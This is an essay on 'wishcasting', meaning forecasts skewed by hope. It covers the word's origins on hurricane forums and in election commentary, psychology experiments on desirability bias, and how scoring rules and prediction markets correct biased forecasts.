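# Wishcasting: When Hopes Pass for Predictions, in Weather, Elections and AI

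## What the word means and where it came from

Wishcasting is an informal word for making a forecast that leans further towards the outcome the forecaster wants than the evidence supports. Wiktionary's entry gives its origin as a blend of "wish" and "forecasting". Weather hobbyists, political commentators and business writers use the word, usually to criticise somebody else's prediction.

A forecaster can hope for an outcome and be wrong about it without wishcasting. Someone who wants snow and forecasts it because every computer model shows it has made an ordinary forecast, even if the snow never comes.

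In *Wishcasting*, Padham (2016), a meteorologist at the Mount Washington Observatory's weather station on a New Hampshire summit, imagined checking the GFS, a global weather model run by the US government, and finding winds of 82 knots (about 94 mph) for the summit. The scientist accepts that number, while the weather enthusiast sees an impressive satellite picture and wonders whether it could be closer to 90. Padham wrote that hoping for a big storm because you want to see one does not make it any likelier, and that the observers call this "wishcasting". Using the model information available that afternoon, Padham forecast gusts of up to 125 mph for the next day (gusts run well above the steady wind), and expressed the hope for something even stronger in a separate sentence.

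Idioms.Online's *What Does Wishcasting Mean?* gives an example from elections. A man is wishcasting if he ignores the polling average, studies a few favourable crosstabs (the figures for small groups of voters) from a month-old survey, and then announces that his candidate is ahead.

Wiktionary's definition is stricter than these examples allow. It covers only conclusions for which there is "no evidence". But the satellite picture was evidence, and so were the crosstabs. People who wishcast can nearly always point to something. They go wrong in how much weight they put on it, which is also why the charge is hard to prove. (Some New Age bloggers use "wishcasting" for "manifesting", the idea that picturing a thing helps bring it about, but that is an unrelated sense.)

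### The hurricane forums

The earliest dated uses of "wishcasting" found so far are about hurricanes. They come from Storm2K, an online forum where amateurs and some professionals discuss tropical weather. Its rules let anyone "take their shot" at predicting a storm's path, under a notice that the posts are not official forecasts. Anyone who came across the word in the last few years probably saw it in political commentary, and the one quotation in Wiktionary's entry comes from a political magazine.

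By early September 2004, hurricanes Charley and Frances had hit Florida, and Ivan and Jeanne were still to come. On the afternoon of 7 September, a thread on the Storm2K forum titled *Why would anyone wishcast* (2004) had more than forty posts. One member thought people wishcast for the same reason they watch NASCAR races, to see a crash. Another had noticed that many of the culprits were teenagers. These members used the word without explaining it, so they presumably already knew it.

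One forum post suggests the word may be two years older. A member called Innotech, from Lafayette, Louisiana, recalled having a strong feeling that Hurricane Lili was coming, and other people calling this wishcasting. The National Weather Service's *Active Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Season Forecast in 2003* (2003) has a photograph of Lili over the Gulf of Mexico on 2 October 2002. Innotech opened the Storm2K account only on 30 August 2004, so if the memory is right, the accusation was made on another site or under another name. This recollection is thin evidence that people used that exact word in 2002. Hobbyists had been arguing about the weather on Usenet, the network of discussion groups that came before web forums, since well before then, and an earlier use may yet turn up there. The evidence so far doesn't show who coined the word.

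Three weeks later, seahawkjd (2004), in *What causes -removed-?*, asked the other members why anyone would wishcast a storm towards their own home when it could kill people. Seahawkjd admitted to having done it too, "without even meaning to". Ola, in Puerto Rico, compared it to jumping out of planes, saying that people want the thrill when they feel safe and that nobody who lives in a mobile home or owns an expensive boat wishcasts. Scorpion had been "quite a wishcaster for Frances" and would do it again. Betrock, who lived just south of Tampa, admitted to two kinds of wishcasting during Jeanne. One was repeating that the storm would turn towards Georgia or the Carolinas, and the other was being sure that it would pass right over the house. The storm did neither, and although the second kind was dread, Betrock called it wishcasting too.

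Some members were already using the word to mean wanting a hurricane, while others used it to mean predicting one because they wanted it. The two meanings came into conflict the following April, when Scorpion (2005) ran a poll titled *Do you wishcast?* Of 38 voters, 8 chose "Yes, no matter what category I want it to come", 17 chose "No, hurricanes are terrible", and 13 said that it depended on the category, the one-to-five scale of a hurricane's strength.

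The poll shows that, on a forum where people posted predictions, a good many of them were hoping for a particular result. Every option was about what voters wanted, so the 21 out of 38 were not admitting to biased forecasts. When a member called cyclonaut objected that wishing cannot move a storm, Scorpion agreed and explained that the point was to ask whether people would like a hurricane to hit their area. The voters were also a few dozen enthusiasts who chose to answer.

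Other members in the thread took the question to be about forecasting anyway. George_r_1961 had given up wishcasting after Hurricane Isabel and the Florida storms, and hoped that being "a lot more objective" would lead to better forecasts. Vbhoutex, who helped run the site, denied ever wishcasting. People had made the accusation when vbhoutex predicted storms for the home area, but vbhoutex said the available information had supported those predictions.

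Then sponger pointed out that most of the forecasts members had labelled as wishcasts in 2004 were for Florida, and that many of them came true. That counts against the accusers, but less than it seems to, because someone who predicted a Florida landfall for every storm, every year, would have looked brilliant in 2004 and foolish in most other years. To tell a good forecaster from a lucky wisher, you would also need the forecasts from quiet seasons, which nobody in the thread had kept.

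### Why the moderators disliked the word

By September 2004, the owners of Storm2K had asked members not to use "wishcasting" as a criticism. In seahawkjd's thread, a member called stormie_skies said the reason, as they understood it, was that people were using the word to insult each other's serious forecasts, and threads quickly went from analysis to name-calling and checking credentials.

Stephanie, who answered on the site's behalf, gave a different reason. When a storm is approaching and the National Hurricane Center has published its projected path, people are deciding whether to leave and where to go. The site had gained many new members that season who wanted reliable information. A post that put the landfall outside the official cone, the area on the map where the storm's centre may go, could convince someone that they were safe, and they might stop preparing.

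This is a good reason to discourage wishcasting but not much of a reason to discourage the word, and a member called Agua, from Biloxi, Mississippi, noticed the difference at once. Agua could not remember the moderators ever chiding anyone for wishcasting, but had many times seen them chide someone for *calling* another member a wishcaster. From the outside, the site seemed to be tacitly encouraging wild predictions, though Agua allowed that the moderators might be dealing with wishcasters by private message.

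Both sides had a point. Calling someone a wishcaster is a claim about their motives, which other people can't determine from a post about wind shear, and vbhoutex was not the only member with a grievance about it. But banning the accusation protects bad forecasts as well as good ones. Stephanie's own test offered a solution, because anyone can check on a map whether a prediction falls outside the official cone. A member could have asked for the reasons behind such a forecast without bringing up the forecaster's motives.

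The archived threads seem to show traces of the policy. "-removed-" repeatedly appears where the grammar calls for "wishcasting", even in the title of seahawkjd's thread, but "wishcast", "wishcaster", the misspelling "wiscasting" and the compound "opposite-wishcasting" are untouched. A moderator deleting by hand would be unlikely to leave the last two, which suggests that a word filter probably replaced the exact string "wishcasting" wherever it stood alone. The filter may have been applied after the posts were written, since no member mentions a missing word and one asks why the site's makers dislike it, as though everyone could still see it.

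### From snow to elections

Hobbyists had even more material for wishcasting in winter than in hurricane season. A February 2007 article in the Sun Journal described Easternuswx, a forum with more than 5,000 posters, about 150 of them professional meteorologists and many of the rest "snow weenies" who wanted a blizzard. The article does not use the word "wishcasting", but it explains the process well. New computer model runs came out every six hours, and in winter at least one of them would probably hint at an enormous storm. A snow lover could wait for that run and believe it, without having to invent anything.

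William M. Briggs, a statistician and consultant who had taught at Cornell, extended the word from weather forecasters to voters in *Wishcasting the 2012 Presidential Election* (2012), which Legal Insurrection published after that year's US election. He wrote that forecasters give higher probabilities of snow for 24 and 25 December than for the two days after, and lower probabilities of rain for the Fourth of July than for the fifth. The weather does not depend on holidays, so the difference must come from forecasters wanting white Christmases and dry holidays. This is a good test because it compares forecasts with each other and does not require knowing what the forecasters were thinking, but Briggs gave no data for it in the article. He then applied the word to doctors judging how long a dying patient has, stockbrokers who recommend shares they own, sports bettors and finally voters, whom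 he had surveyed himself.

The comments suggest the term was new to a political audience. One reader had never heard of "wish-casting" and thought it described their own hopes for Mitt Romney, the losing candidate, pretty well. Another asked about "FEARcasting", meaning pessimists who had predicted a defeat because they feared it. Betrock had described this opposite error on Storm2K eight years earlier without naming it.

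Briggs used the word again after the next presidential election. On 9 November 2016, the day after Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton, The Washington Times (2016) quoted him on why the press had expected the reverse. He called wishcasting "a type of confirmation bias well known to meteorologists", in which people give the evidence for what they strongly desire more weight than it deserves. This is a better definition than Wiktionary's, since it turns on weight. His case against the press was weaker. He asked whether anyone could doubt that the elite media were desperate for Clinton to win, which at most establishes the wish. The same article reported that more than thirty polls had Clinton ahead in Wisconsin, a state she lost. A forecaster who did not care who won, and who trusted those polls, would have made the same mistake. Briggs himself thought that the big pollsters had missed "shy"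 Trump voters, and that explanation needs no wishing at all. (Nate Silver, the best-known American election forecaster, also appears in the article, but the word there is Briggs's.)

Briggs is the earliest link found so far between the forecasters' slang and elections. Both times he told his readers that meteorologists already knew the problem, an explanation that later writers dropped. Boyd's *Word of the Day* collects two examples. In 2020 Sarah Longwell, in the political magazine The Bulwark, accused President Trump of "'one day it will just disappear' wishcasting" about the coronavirus pandemic. In 2024 Joe Fassler reported in The New York Times on companies that grow meat from animal cells. They had built expensive plants and pushed for government approval before solving the most basic technical problems, and a biotechnology expert, Dave Humbird, said that the industry had "wishcast"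 its way to market readiness. Humbird's use broadened the word again, because he was criticising a business plan. The companies had acted on the plan's forecast that the technology would be ready in time.

Forecasting has meanwhile become a pastime. Metaculus is a website where people post probabilities for future events. According to its *FAQ*, it "keeps score for thousands of forecasters", and it also combines their answers into a single forecast. Manifold is a prediction market that runs mainly on play money. Users write their own questions and bet on them, and the price of a bet serves as the probability. It is unclear when either community picked up the word "wishcasting". Both sites keep a record of who predicted what and how it turned out, which nobody on Storm2K could produce in 2004.

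Weather hobbyists still use the word in its older sense, which blurs believing and wanting. The Hypothetical Hurricanes Wiki's *Dictionary*, a glossary by people who invent imaginary storms for fun, defines a wishcaster as someone who believes that storms will always grow strong, but the user in its example says only that he wanted Hurricane Dorian to reach Category 5. The glossary also defines a "downcaster" as someone who wishes a storm away, and a "doomcaster" as an extreme wishcaster who wants a powerful storm to hit land.

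Wishcasters sometimes get a little support from science. In a thread titled *November 2025* on a forum about weather in the American South, a member passed on some news from a Dr. Lackmann. One of Lackmann's doctoral students had rerun the January 2000 snowstorm on an updated version of the GFS weather model, which still missed it completely. According to the member, Lackmann said the result suggested there was some real merit to wishcasting snow.

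## Telling wishcasting from hype, fear and honest error

Anyone who accuses a forecaster of wishcasting is claiming that the forecaster wants the outcome, that the forecast favours it more than the evidence justifies, and that this desire caused the bias. If any of these claims is false, the accusation is wrong.

Accusers usually show only that the forecaster wanted the outcome, as Briggs did in The Washington Times. But such wishes are easy to find on every side of a question. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the example of colonising the moon. Decades of science fiction may have swayed supporters, and a fondness for green forests may have swayed opponents, so a critic can dismiss either group without knowing anything about rockets.

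Wanting something to be true doesn't reliably make people believe it. Thaler (2020), in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning*, found that people trusted good news about matters such as childhood leukaemia no more than bad news, although they favoured news that flattered their political party or themselves.

To prove that a forecast is skewed, an accuser needs a benchmark, such as how often similar storms have hit the same coast or what forecasters with no stake predicted from the same data. To prove that a wish skewed it, the accuser needs a comparison in which the wish changes while the evidence stays the same. They could compare two forecasters who have the same data but opposite hopes, or compare one forecaster's record on questions they care about with their record on questions they don't. Briggs's comparison of snow forecasts around Christmas was a test of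 this kind.

### How a wish bends a forecast

Wishes usually affect predictions through the over-weighting that Briggs described. *The Heart Trumps the Head* (Tappin, van der Leer and McKay, 2017) found this before the 2016 election. People adjusted their beliefs more in response to polling evidence that favoured the candidate they wanted, whichever candidate they expected to win.

Suppose a company has promised a product by June, and the odds of it arriving on time start out even. Three pieces of good news then each double the odds, and three pieces of bad news each halve them. These changes cancel out, so the correct probability is still 50%.

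A forecaster who is hoping for June invents nothing and takes account of all six items, but gives the good news one and a half times its proper weight and the bad news half. The weights apply to the logarithm of each item's effect, so the three good items count as 4.5 doublings of the odds and the three bad items as 1.5 halvings. That leaves three doublings, so the odds are 8 to 1 and the forecast is 89%.

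Milder weights of 1.1 and 0.9 would give only 60%, but the error grows with more evidence. After thirty good items and thirty bad ones, the right answer is still 50%, while the mildly hopeful forecaster has reached odds of 64 to 1, or more than 98%. More research can therefore make a biased forecaster both more wrong and more confident.

A forecaster can also reach 8 to 1 by weighing the three good items correctly and never looking at the bad ones. Fallacy Files, a website about errors in reasoning, quotes the psychologist Ray Hyman on people who wanted to believe that a medium was bringing them messages from the dead, and who dealt with conspicuous cheating "by simply not looking". The forecast is 89% either way, so you can't tell from the number alone which mistake the forecaster made.

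It can't show that there was a wish behind it either. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024) also gave good and bad news separate weights, and tested this on 88 people who guessed the share of red balls in an urn from a few draws. In half of the tasks, more red balls meant more money. Some people looked optimistic, but 28.6% of those classifications disappeared when the analysis allowed for one more kind of error, most importantly over-reacting to streaks such as three red balls in a row. Gonzalez-Fernandez points out that the lost classifications were not necessarily wrong. But they were uncertain even though the experimenter knew exactly what evidence each person had seen, which nobody knows about a stranger on a forum.

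Economists have a different model, in which people trade accuracy for pleasant beliefs. Burgh and Melo (2024), in *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking*, imagine a person who chooses the belief that maximises

expected pleasure under that belief − δ × its distance from the honest probability,

where δ is the price of self-deception. With one standard measure of distance, called Kullback-Leibler divergence, the wish multiplies the honest odds by e raised to the power of (the gain in pleasure ÷ δ). If the good outcome is worth 4, the bad one 0 and δ is 1, even odds become about 55 to 1, or 98%. With another common measure, the same person goes from even odds to complete certainty, which Burgh and Melo call "cognitive censorship". With a third, an outcome that honestly has no chance at all gets a probability of three quarters. Since the answer depends so heavily on the choice of measure, the model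 explains how a trade-off could produce wishcasting but can't predict how much of it to expect.

The two models differ in ways that can be observed. A forecaster who over-weights good news stays at 50% until some news arrives. The person in Burgh and Melo's model leans toward the hoped-for outcome from the start, but leans less as the drawbacks of self-deception grow. The economists Bénabou and Tirole likewise expect motivated beliefs to respond to drawbacks and stakes, though they say the trade-off is usually implicit.

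In *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, Hyland and Albarracin (2025) measure how far a person's new belief is from the old one, and count lost standing with friends and colleagues among the drawbacks of changing it. On their account, a forecaster might stick to an old prediction mainly because retracting it would be embarrassing, which an outsider could easily mistake for hope.

### Hype, dread and other near relations

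Wishful thinking is a broader term than wishcasting. It covers private beliefs, and beliefs about the past and present as well as the future. The medium's clients were thinking wishfully about what was happening in front of them, but they weren't forecasting anything.

Hype is a strategic forecast, which its author shades to influence an audience and may not believe. Strategic forecasts can also understate a danger. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, described an argument that scientists play down the worst cases because they want to engage the public and research suggests that frightening people is a poor way to do so. If any scientist does this, their private estimate is gloomier than their public one, whereas a wishcaster's private and public estimates are the same. Evidence of what someone believes in private, such as an internal memo or a bet, can therefore distinguish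 a strategic forecast from wishcasting, but studying the public forecast alone can't.

Fearcasting reverses the weights. If the unwelcome news in the June example gets a weight of 1.5 and the welcome news 0.5, the forecast falls to 11%. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), called this "morbid thinking" and noticed that people seldom accuse each other of it. He thought this was because most people are morbid thinkers themselves, so they challenge optimists and agree with pessimists. His evidence was mostly about what people discuss, such as gloomy news and complaints about the day. One of his readers replied that bad news calls for more detail because somebody has to fix the problem. People can talk about disasters often and still give them sensible probabilities. Boarding up the windows at 11% isn't necessarily fearcasting either, if the house is valuable enough to justify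 the precaution.

The planning fallacy, named by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is the habit of underestimating how long a project will take even when similar projects have overrun. It happens because people picture the steps of the plan and leave out the delays they can't picture. This doesn't require a wish, so an engineer who opposes a new bridge may still underestimate how long it will take because the plan doesn't allow for floods or lawsuits. But planners usually want to finish, so the planning fallacy and wishcasting often occur together. A reasonable first step in telling them apart is to show the planner how long earlier bridges took, since those times include the kinds of delays the plan left out. If the planner then finds reasons why none of those bridges count, wishing becomes a better explanation.

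Some statements only look like forecasts. A manager who tells the staff "we will ship in June" may be setting a target, and it makes no sense to grade a target as a probability. Other predictions help to bring about what they predict. If a confident announcement attracts investors and engineers, shipping in June becomes more likely, and a forecaster can fairly count that effect if they don't exaggerate it. A storm forecaster can't defend a prediction this way, because announcements don't affect hurricanes.

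### Three hard cases

In *Why would anyone wishcast*, Innotech wrote more about being accused of wishcasting Hurricane Lili. Innotech first felt that the storm was coming to Lafayette when it was south of Cuba, and the feeling grew as Lili approached and strengthened. Lili came ashore about 30 miles southeast of the town, and the eye passed just south of it. Innotech denied having wished for this, and thought people dropped the accusation afterwards.

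They may have been right to drop it, but the landfall isn't a good enough reason. Suppose the best available forecast gave that stretch of coast a 20% chance. Someone who was certain would have been far too confident, but would still have been right one time in five. The hit does count a little in Innotech's favour, because sound forecasts come true more often than unsound ones. To judge better, you would need the official forecast from the day the feeling started and a list of Innotech's other gut feelings. Innotech also grew more certain as the storm got closer, as anybody would have, so the "gut feeling" may have been an ordinary reading of the weather map.

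The next member to reply, NateFLA, cited a gut feeling about Hurricane Charley as further support. NateFLA had told friends that the storm would suddenly strengthen just before it arrived and that they should leave town. Charley did strengthen, but it missed them. NateFLA remembered this as a success, which shows why a list made at the time is more reliable than memory.

A founder who believes his own pitch isn't hyping, because he has no lower private estimate. But he may believe it because he needs to persuade investors. Thaler cites experiments in which people came to believe things that helped them win arguments and persuade others. If the founder's estimate is too high, and he would have given a lower one if he had no investors to convince, he is wishcasting.

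Even if the founder has invested his own savings, he may not believe his forecast. Burgh and Melo prove that, in their model, a wishful thinker makes the same choices as someone with accurate beliefs and different tastes. The founder may know that the odds are poor and like long shots. Checking his sincerity therefore requires asking him for a probability as well as looking at what he does with his money.

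Burgh and Melo also show how belief can follow commitment. In one of their examples, an event has an even chance of happening. A bet for or against it pays 4 if it wins and nothing if it loses, while a safe option always pays 3. The safe option is best at the true odds, since each bet pays an average of 2, but their wishful thinker finds all three options equally attractive. After choosing either bet, this person is certain of winning it. A founder who thought this way would have been just as sure of the rival company's product if he had started that company instead.

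EmeraldCoast1, a member from Pensacola, had conflicting wishes. They owned a house and had children to worry about, but they had also nailed every hurricane clip onto the roof trusses themselves, and part of them wanted "to see the construction tested - and pass". An accuser could have blamed a forecast of a direct hit on the wish for a test, or a forecast of a miss on concern for the children. Because a wish could explain either forecast, it was not evidence against either. But EmeraldCoast1 wanted the roof to survive the test, so a real wishcast should have leaned towards a moderate hurricane, and an accuser could have checked for that.

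### Whether motive is a reason to doubt a forecast

In the 1940s C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, invented the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis imagines a man who has done his accounts and believes he has a large bank balance. Lewis says the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to work through the sum yourself. If the arithmetic is wrong, you can go on to discuss the man's psychology. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis as saying that the Bulverist thinks other people's beliefs have causes but his own have reasons.

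Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, seems to take the opposite view. In his example, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and various imperfect signs suggest which. A clever arguer works for the owner of box B, who outbid the other box's owner. He writes "box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first, then writes down an 85% probability that the diamond is in box B. Nothing the arguer writes above his conclusion changes the fact that it depends on the bids, whereas the inquirer's depends on the boxes.

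Lewis and Yudkowsky are answering different questions. You can add up the accounts of Lewis's man yourself, so you don't have to trust him, and his hopes are irrelevant. Yudkowsky's arguer has chosen which evidence you see. When a forecast comes as a bare number, or with evidence the forecaster selected, you are relying on the forecaster to respond to the facts, so it matters whether the forecast would have been the same whatever the facts were.

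Motive justifies only a limited discount, though. If the arguer would have said "box B" regardless, his claim should leave your estimate unchanged, and it is no reason to bet on box A. Most forecasters fall between that arguer and one whose wishes have no influence, and what they say against their wishes is stronger evidence than what they say in favour of them. Suppose a founder would announce "on time" in 90% of the cases where the product will be on time and in 60% of the cases where it won't. If you start at even odds, that announcement should raise your estimate of an on-time launch to 60%. If the founder instead admits to a delay, your estimate should fall to 20%, because people who want to launch on time don't often say they will be late.

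A reply to Yudkowsky, *Against the Bottom Line*, adds that every conclusion comes from some process, whether physics, a car manual or a Ouija board, and should be judged by how good that process is. A wish is a reason for doubt only to the extent that it makes the process worse, and the person who has the wish may also have better information. Slate Star Codex makes this point about immigrants, who have a stake in immigration policy and probably know more about it than the average citizen. The founder likewise has a stake in the product and probably knows more about it than most people do.

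Alexander still thinks it is fair to point out a bias if it is new and surprising information, for instance that a drug's maker ran the study showing that the drug works, or if somebody can measure the bias or point to a less biased source. In public arguments, he thinks most other accusations of bias do more harm than good. Yudkowsky also ends *The Bottom Line* by calling it a caution for your own thinking, and he warns that "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument.

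Both writers are more comfortable with people who suspect their own bias. Alexander thinks he is probably biased against communism because many communists he met were nasty to him, so he reads more communist books and looks for their best arguments. A forecaster who badly wants a June launch could do the same by asking the engineer who expects a September launch to explain why.

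## How far hopes shift forecasts, and what corrects them

Briggs tried to measure wishcasting as well as name it. Shortly after the 2012 party conventions, he asked 506 registered voters who would win the presidential election and whom they wanted to win. He reported in Legal Insurrection that 80% of those who picked Mitt Romney wanted Romney, and 90% of those who picked Barack Obama wanted Obama. Briggs said he had no idea what Romney's true chance was, so he used 50% as an example and subtracted it from each figure. The result was a "wishcasting bias" of 30 points for Romney's side and 40 for Obama's.

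This subtraction can find a bias where there is none. Suppose 80 out of 100 voters want Romney to win, and all 100 predict the winner by tossing a coin. About 50 will predict Romney, and about 40 of those will want him, the same 80% as in the whole group. Briggs's measure gives 30 points even though wishes had no effect on the predictions. He should have grouped voters by the candidate they wanted and counted how often each group predicted that candidate would win. In the coin-toss example, both groups do so about half the time.

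Briggs's figures do contain a real pattern, though. If everyone wanted either Romney or Obama to win, the odds of wanting Romney were 4 to 1 among people who predicted a Romney win and 1 to 9 among people who predicted an Obama win. The first odds are 36 times the second, an "odds ratio" that would be 1 if people had predicted by tossing a coin. The ratio is the same whether you compare the wishes of people who made different predictions or the predictions of people with different wishes, so Briggs's survey can be compared with one from 1932. *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reports that 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters in that survey predicted he would win and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters predicted a Hoover victory, which also gives an odds ratio of about 36.

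Neither survey shows that wishing caused the predictions. Some people back a candidate because they expect him to win, and others know something about him that makes them like him and expect him to do well. Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010), in *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, tried to separate these possibilities by questioning uncommitted young voters four times in the month before that election. The voters' preferences shaped their later expectations, but not the reverse. This is better evidence of wishing, although campaign news that made people like a candidate first and expect him to win later would produce the same pattern.

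### Experiments that create a wish

Experimenters can test whether hopes shape forecasts, rather than the reverse, by choosing which outcome people will want. Krizan and Windschitl collected 17 reports of experiments on desirability bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because you want it. Many used a card game that Marks published in 1951. Children knew what share of each pack was picture cards, and drawing a picture either won or lost them a point. When one card in ten was a picture, almost half of the children expected to draw one if it would win a point, and none did if it would lose one. Undergraduates who played a similar game showed a weaker bias, with 61% across all the packs expecting the marked card when it won points and 48% when it lost them.

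Krizan and Windschitl calculated an odds ratio of 2.26 across 12 samples with 841 people, excluding children. This is roughly equivalent to 60% of people predicting a card when it pays and 40% predicting it when it costs them. But when researchers asked people for the probability of drawing the card, the average effect was practically zero (0.01 standard deviations, in 9 samples with 286 people).

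The likely reason is that players can work out the probability from the pack. Someone who knows that half the cards are marked will say 50%, whatever is at stake. If they have to answer yes or no, the pack favors neither answer, so they give the one they like. In *The desirability bias in predictions*, Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) called this "biased guessing" and supported the explanation with five more experiments. A wish can therefore decide a yes-or-no prediction without changing the belief behind it. Asking a forecaster for a probability is an easy way to check whether this has happened.

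Storms and elections, unlike draws from a deck with a known number of marked cards, don't have odds that people can work out by counting. In five experiments on contests between people or firms, with 409 participants in total, wishes did raise the stated probabilities, by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call that a small effect, and the individual results varied a lot. In one experiment, Klein promised people $15 if a particular contestant won a dot-estimation game. The promise made no difference to people who had seen no evidence, but it did once they had learned the result of the first round. This fits the idea that wishes affect how much weight people give to evidence.

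In Krizan and Windschitl's own experiment, people who would earn more if their teammate won a trivia contest were too optimistic about easy subjects, such as fast-food chains, and too pessimistic about hard ones, such as baroque music. They probably thought about how hard baroque music would be for their teammate and forgot that it would be hard for the opponent too. Since wishing can't explain their pessimism, it may not fully explain their optimism either.

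In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1993), Bar-Hillel and Budescu looked for the bias in seven experiments and found hardly any. People estimated the chance of drawing a coloured bead, of one firm beating another to a contract, and of the Dow Jones share index moving more than 20 points in a week. The researchers found slight evidence only once, when people stood to win a prize if one contestant in a story won. Desire may not explain even that result, because people also rate a football team's chances higher when an experimenter merely draws their attention to that team.

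### Football fans and voters

A small prize may not make people hope strongly enough to reveal much about how hope affects their forecasts. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) raised this objection in *Hope Over Experience* and studied people who already cared, fans of National Football League teams. In 2008, 386 fans predicted game results over a 17-week season, with small payments for accuracy. They were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favourite. The difference was still 16 points after the researchers adjusted for the bookmakers' forecasts, team quality and how well the fans knew the teams.

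Some of the fans also rated how badly they wanted their team to win that week, and they were more optimistic when they wanted it more. But they gave these ratings after making their predictions, so a confident prediction may have raised the rating.

Pacific Standard's *Hope, the Quintessential Sports Fan Emotion* describes a way to show the bias without knowing the true probabilities, which Briggs lacked. Fans collectively expected their favourite teams to win more than 300 games in a season when the league played only 256, so some of them had to be wrong whatever the results.

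Massey and colleagues found that fans were as biased towards their favourite team after four months as after four weeks, even though they saw the results every week. The fans did get better at telling which games their team would win and which it would lose. A forecaster's predictions can therefore become more accurate while staying biased in the same direction.

Offering fans more money for a correct prediction didn't do much to curb their optimism. In *Is Optimism Real?*, Simmons and Massey (2012) offered 770 fans either $5 or $50 for predicting the winner of one game. Of the fans whose own team was playing, 81.0% picked it when offered $5 and 75.7% when offered $50, a difference that could easily be chance. Many of them supported the better team and were right to pick it. But neutral fans' odds of picking the stronger team were nearly five times those of the weaker team's fans.

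A large part of the fans' bias was evidently belief, not just loyalty. Simmons and Massey looked separately at 313 "true believers", who said that they genuinely believed their prediction, gave it more than a 50% chance, would be more surprised if it failed than if it came true, and were extremely keen to be accurate. They were somewhat less biased than the rest, but still clearly biased.

Voters' forecasts differ by similar amounts. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) reports that committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differed by 20 to 30% in the chances they gave each side. *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election* (2012), based on more than 19,000 people, also found that partisans' forecasts favoured their own candidate, though education and skill with numbers reduced the bias.

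The opposing biases of these 19,000 amateurs balanced out, and their combined forecasts for the states beat both FiveThirtyEight, Nate Silver's forecast from polls, and Intrade, a prediction market. This depended on having partisans of both kinds. Averaging the forecasts of a snow forum's members wouldn't remove their bias, because they share a hope for snow.

### What scoring rules can fix

The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes that a product has a 30% chance of launching on time but publishes 60% to please investors. By her own beliefs, she should expect a score of

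0.3 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.30.

If she had published 30%, she would expect

0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × (0 − 0.3)² = 0.21.

The extra 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 she added. Any misreporting worsens her expected score by the square of the gap between her forecast and her belief, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should publish what she believes. This makes the Brier score a good defence against strategic forecasts, provided the score matters enough to her. Moving 30% to 35% worsens her expected score by 0.0025, and a little publicity might matter more to her.

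Wishcasting is a different problem because the wish has already changed the forecaster's belief. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that a product will launch on time, but the forecaster has convinced herself it is 60%. She now expects a penalty of 0.24 if she publishes 60% and 0.33 if she publishes 30%, so the scoring rule gives her an incentive to publish the wishful number. If such products launch on time 30% of the time, her penalty will average 0.30, which is worse than she expected.

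She would need many forecasts to discover this. If she forecasts only one product and it happens to launch on time, her 60% scores 0.16 and a sober colleague's 30% scores 0.49. Over a hundred similar products, she could check her calibration by comparing her average forecast with the share that launched on time. If her forecasts are too high only for products she wants to succeed, she has good reason to suspect wishful thinking. But the football fans got plenty of such feedback and stayed biased, so she may have to correct her numbers deliberately.

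### Partisans in prediction markets

If hopeful traders push a price too high in a prediction market, people who don't share their hopes have a reason to correct it, because they can profit by selling to them. During the 2024 presidential election, prediction markets gave Donald Trump a better chance than poll-based forecasts did, and critics suspected that the traders, mostly young men, were betting on the candidate they liked.

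Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, checked this with trading records from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money. They found partisan trading, but it favored Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on her and earned the worst returns. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the money, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of the area where they lived.

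Kalshi's forecasts were also more accurate. Its average Brier score for the national race was 0.185, compared with 0.241 for Silver's newer forecast, Silver Bulletin, and 0.252 for both FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. But this comparison covers only one election. In the last month, the markets gave Trump a 57 to 60% chance of winning and the poll forecasts gave him 50 to 51%, so the poll forecasts would have scored better if Harris had won. Trump also won all seven of the closest states, so they aren't seven independent tests.

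The trading records are more informative, although a trader's neighbourhood only roughly indicates their politics. A Trump supporter in Brooklyn who bet on Trump would have looked like someone betting against their own side. For PredictIt, a smaller market, Crane and Strumpf had the traders' party registrations, which showed a plain bias. In 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, while registered Democrats put 36% on him. PredictIt let nobody invest more than $850 in a contract, which limited how much an unbiased trader could offset the bias.

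Kalshi did worst where there was little money to be made. Its markets on 24 seats in the House of Representatives attracted only $236,000 and scored 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192. The Kalshi markets were open for just six days, so the result may have been bad luck, but it fits the idea that prices are accurate only when traders have a reason to correct them.

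Kalshi supplied the data for this study, but its findings have some support from elsewhere. Crane and Strumpf cite work by Zitzewitz, who found no sign in prices from 1880 to 2025 that bettors had overpriced candidates of the left or the right. Prices can still be wrong for other reasons. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which covers 353 million trades on Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, found that prices in political markets stayed too close to 50%. This makes favourites of any party look weaker than they are.

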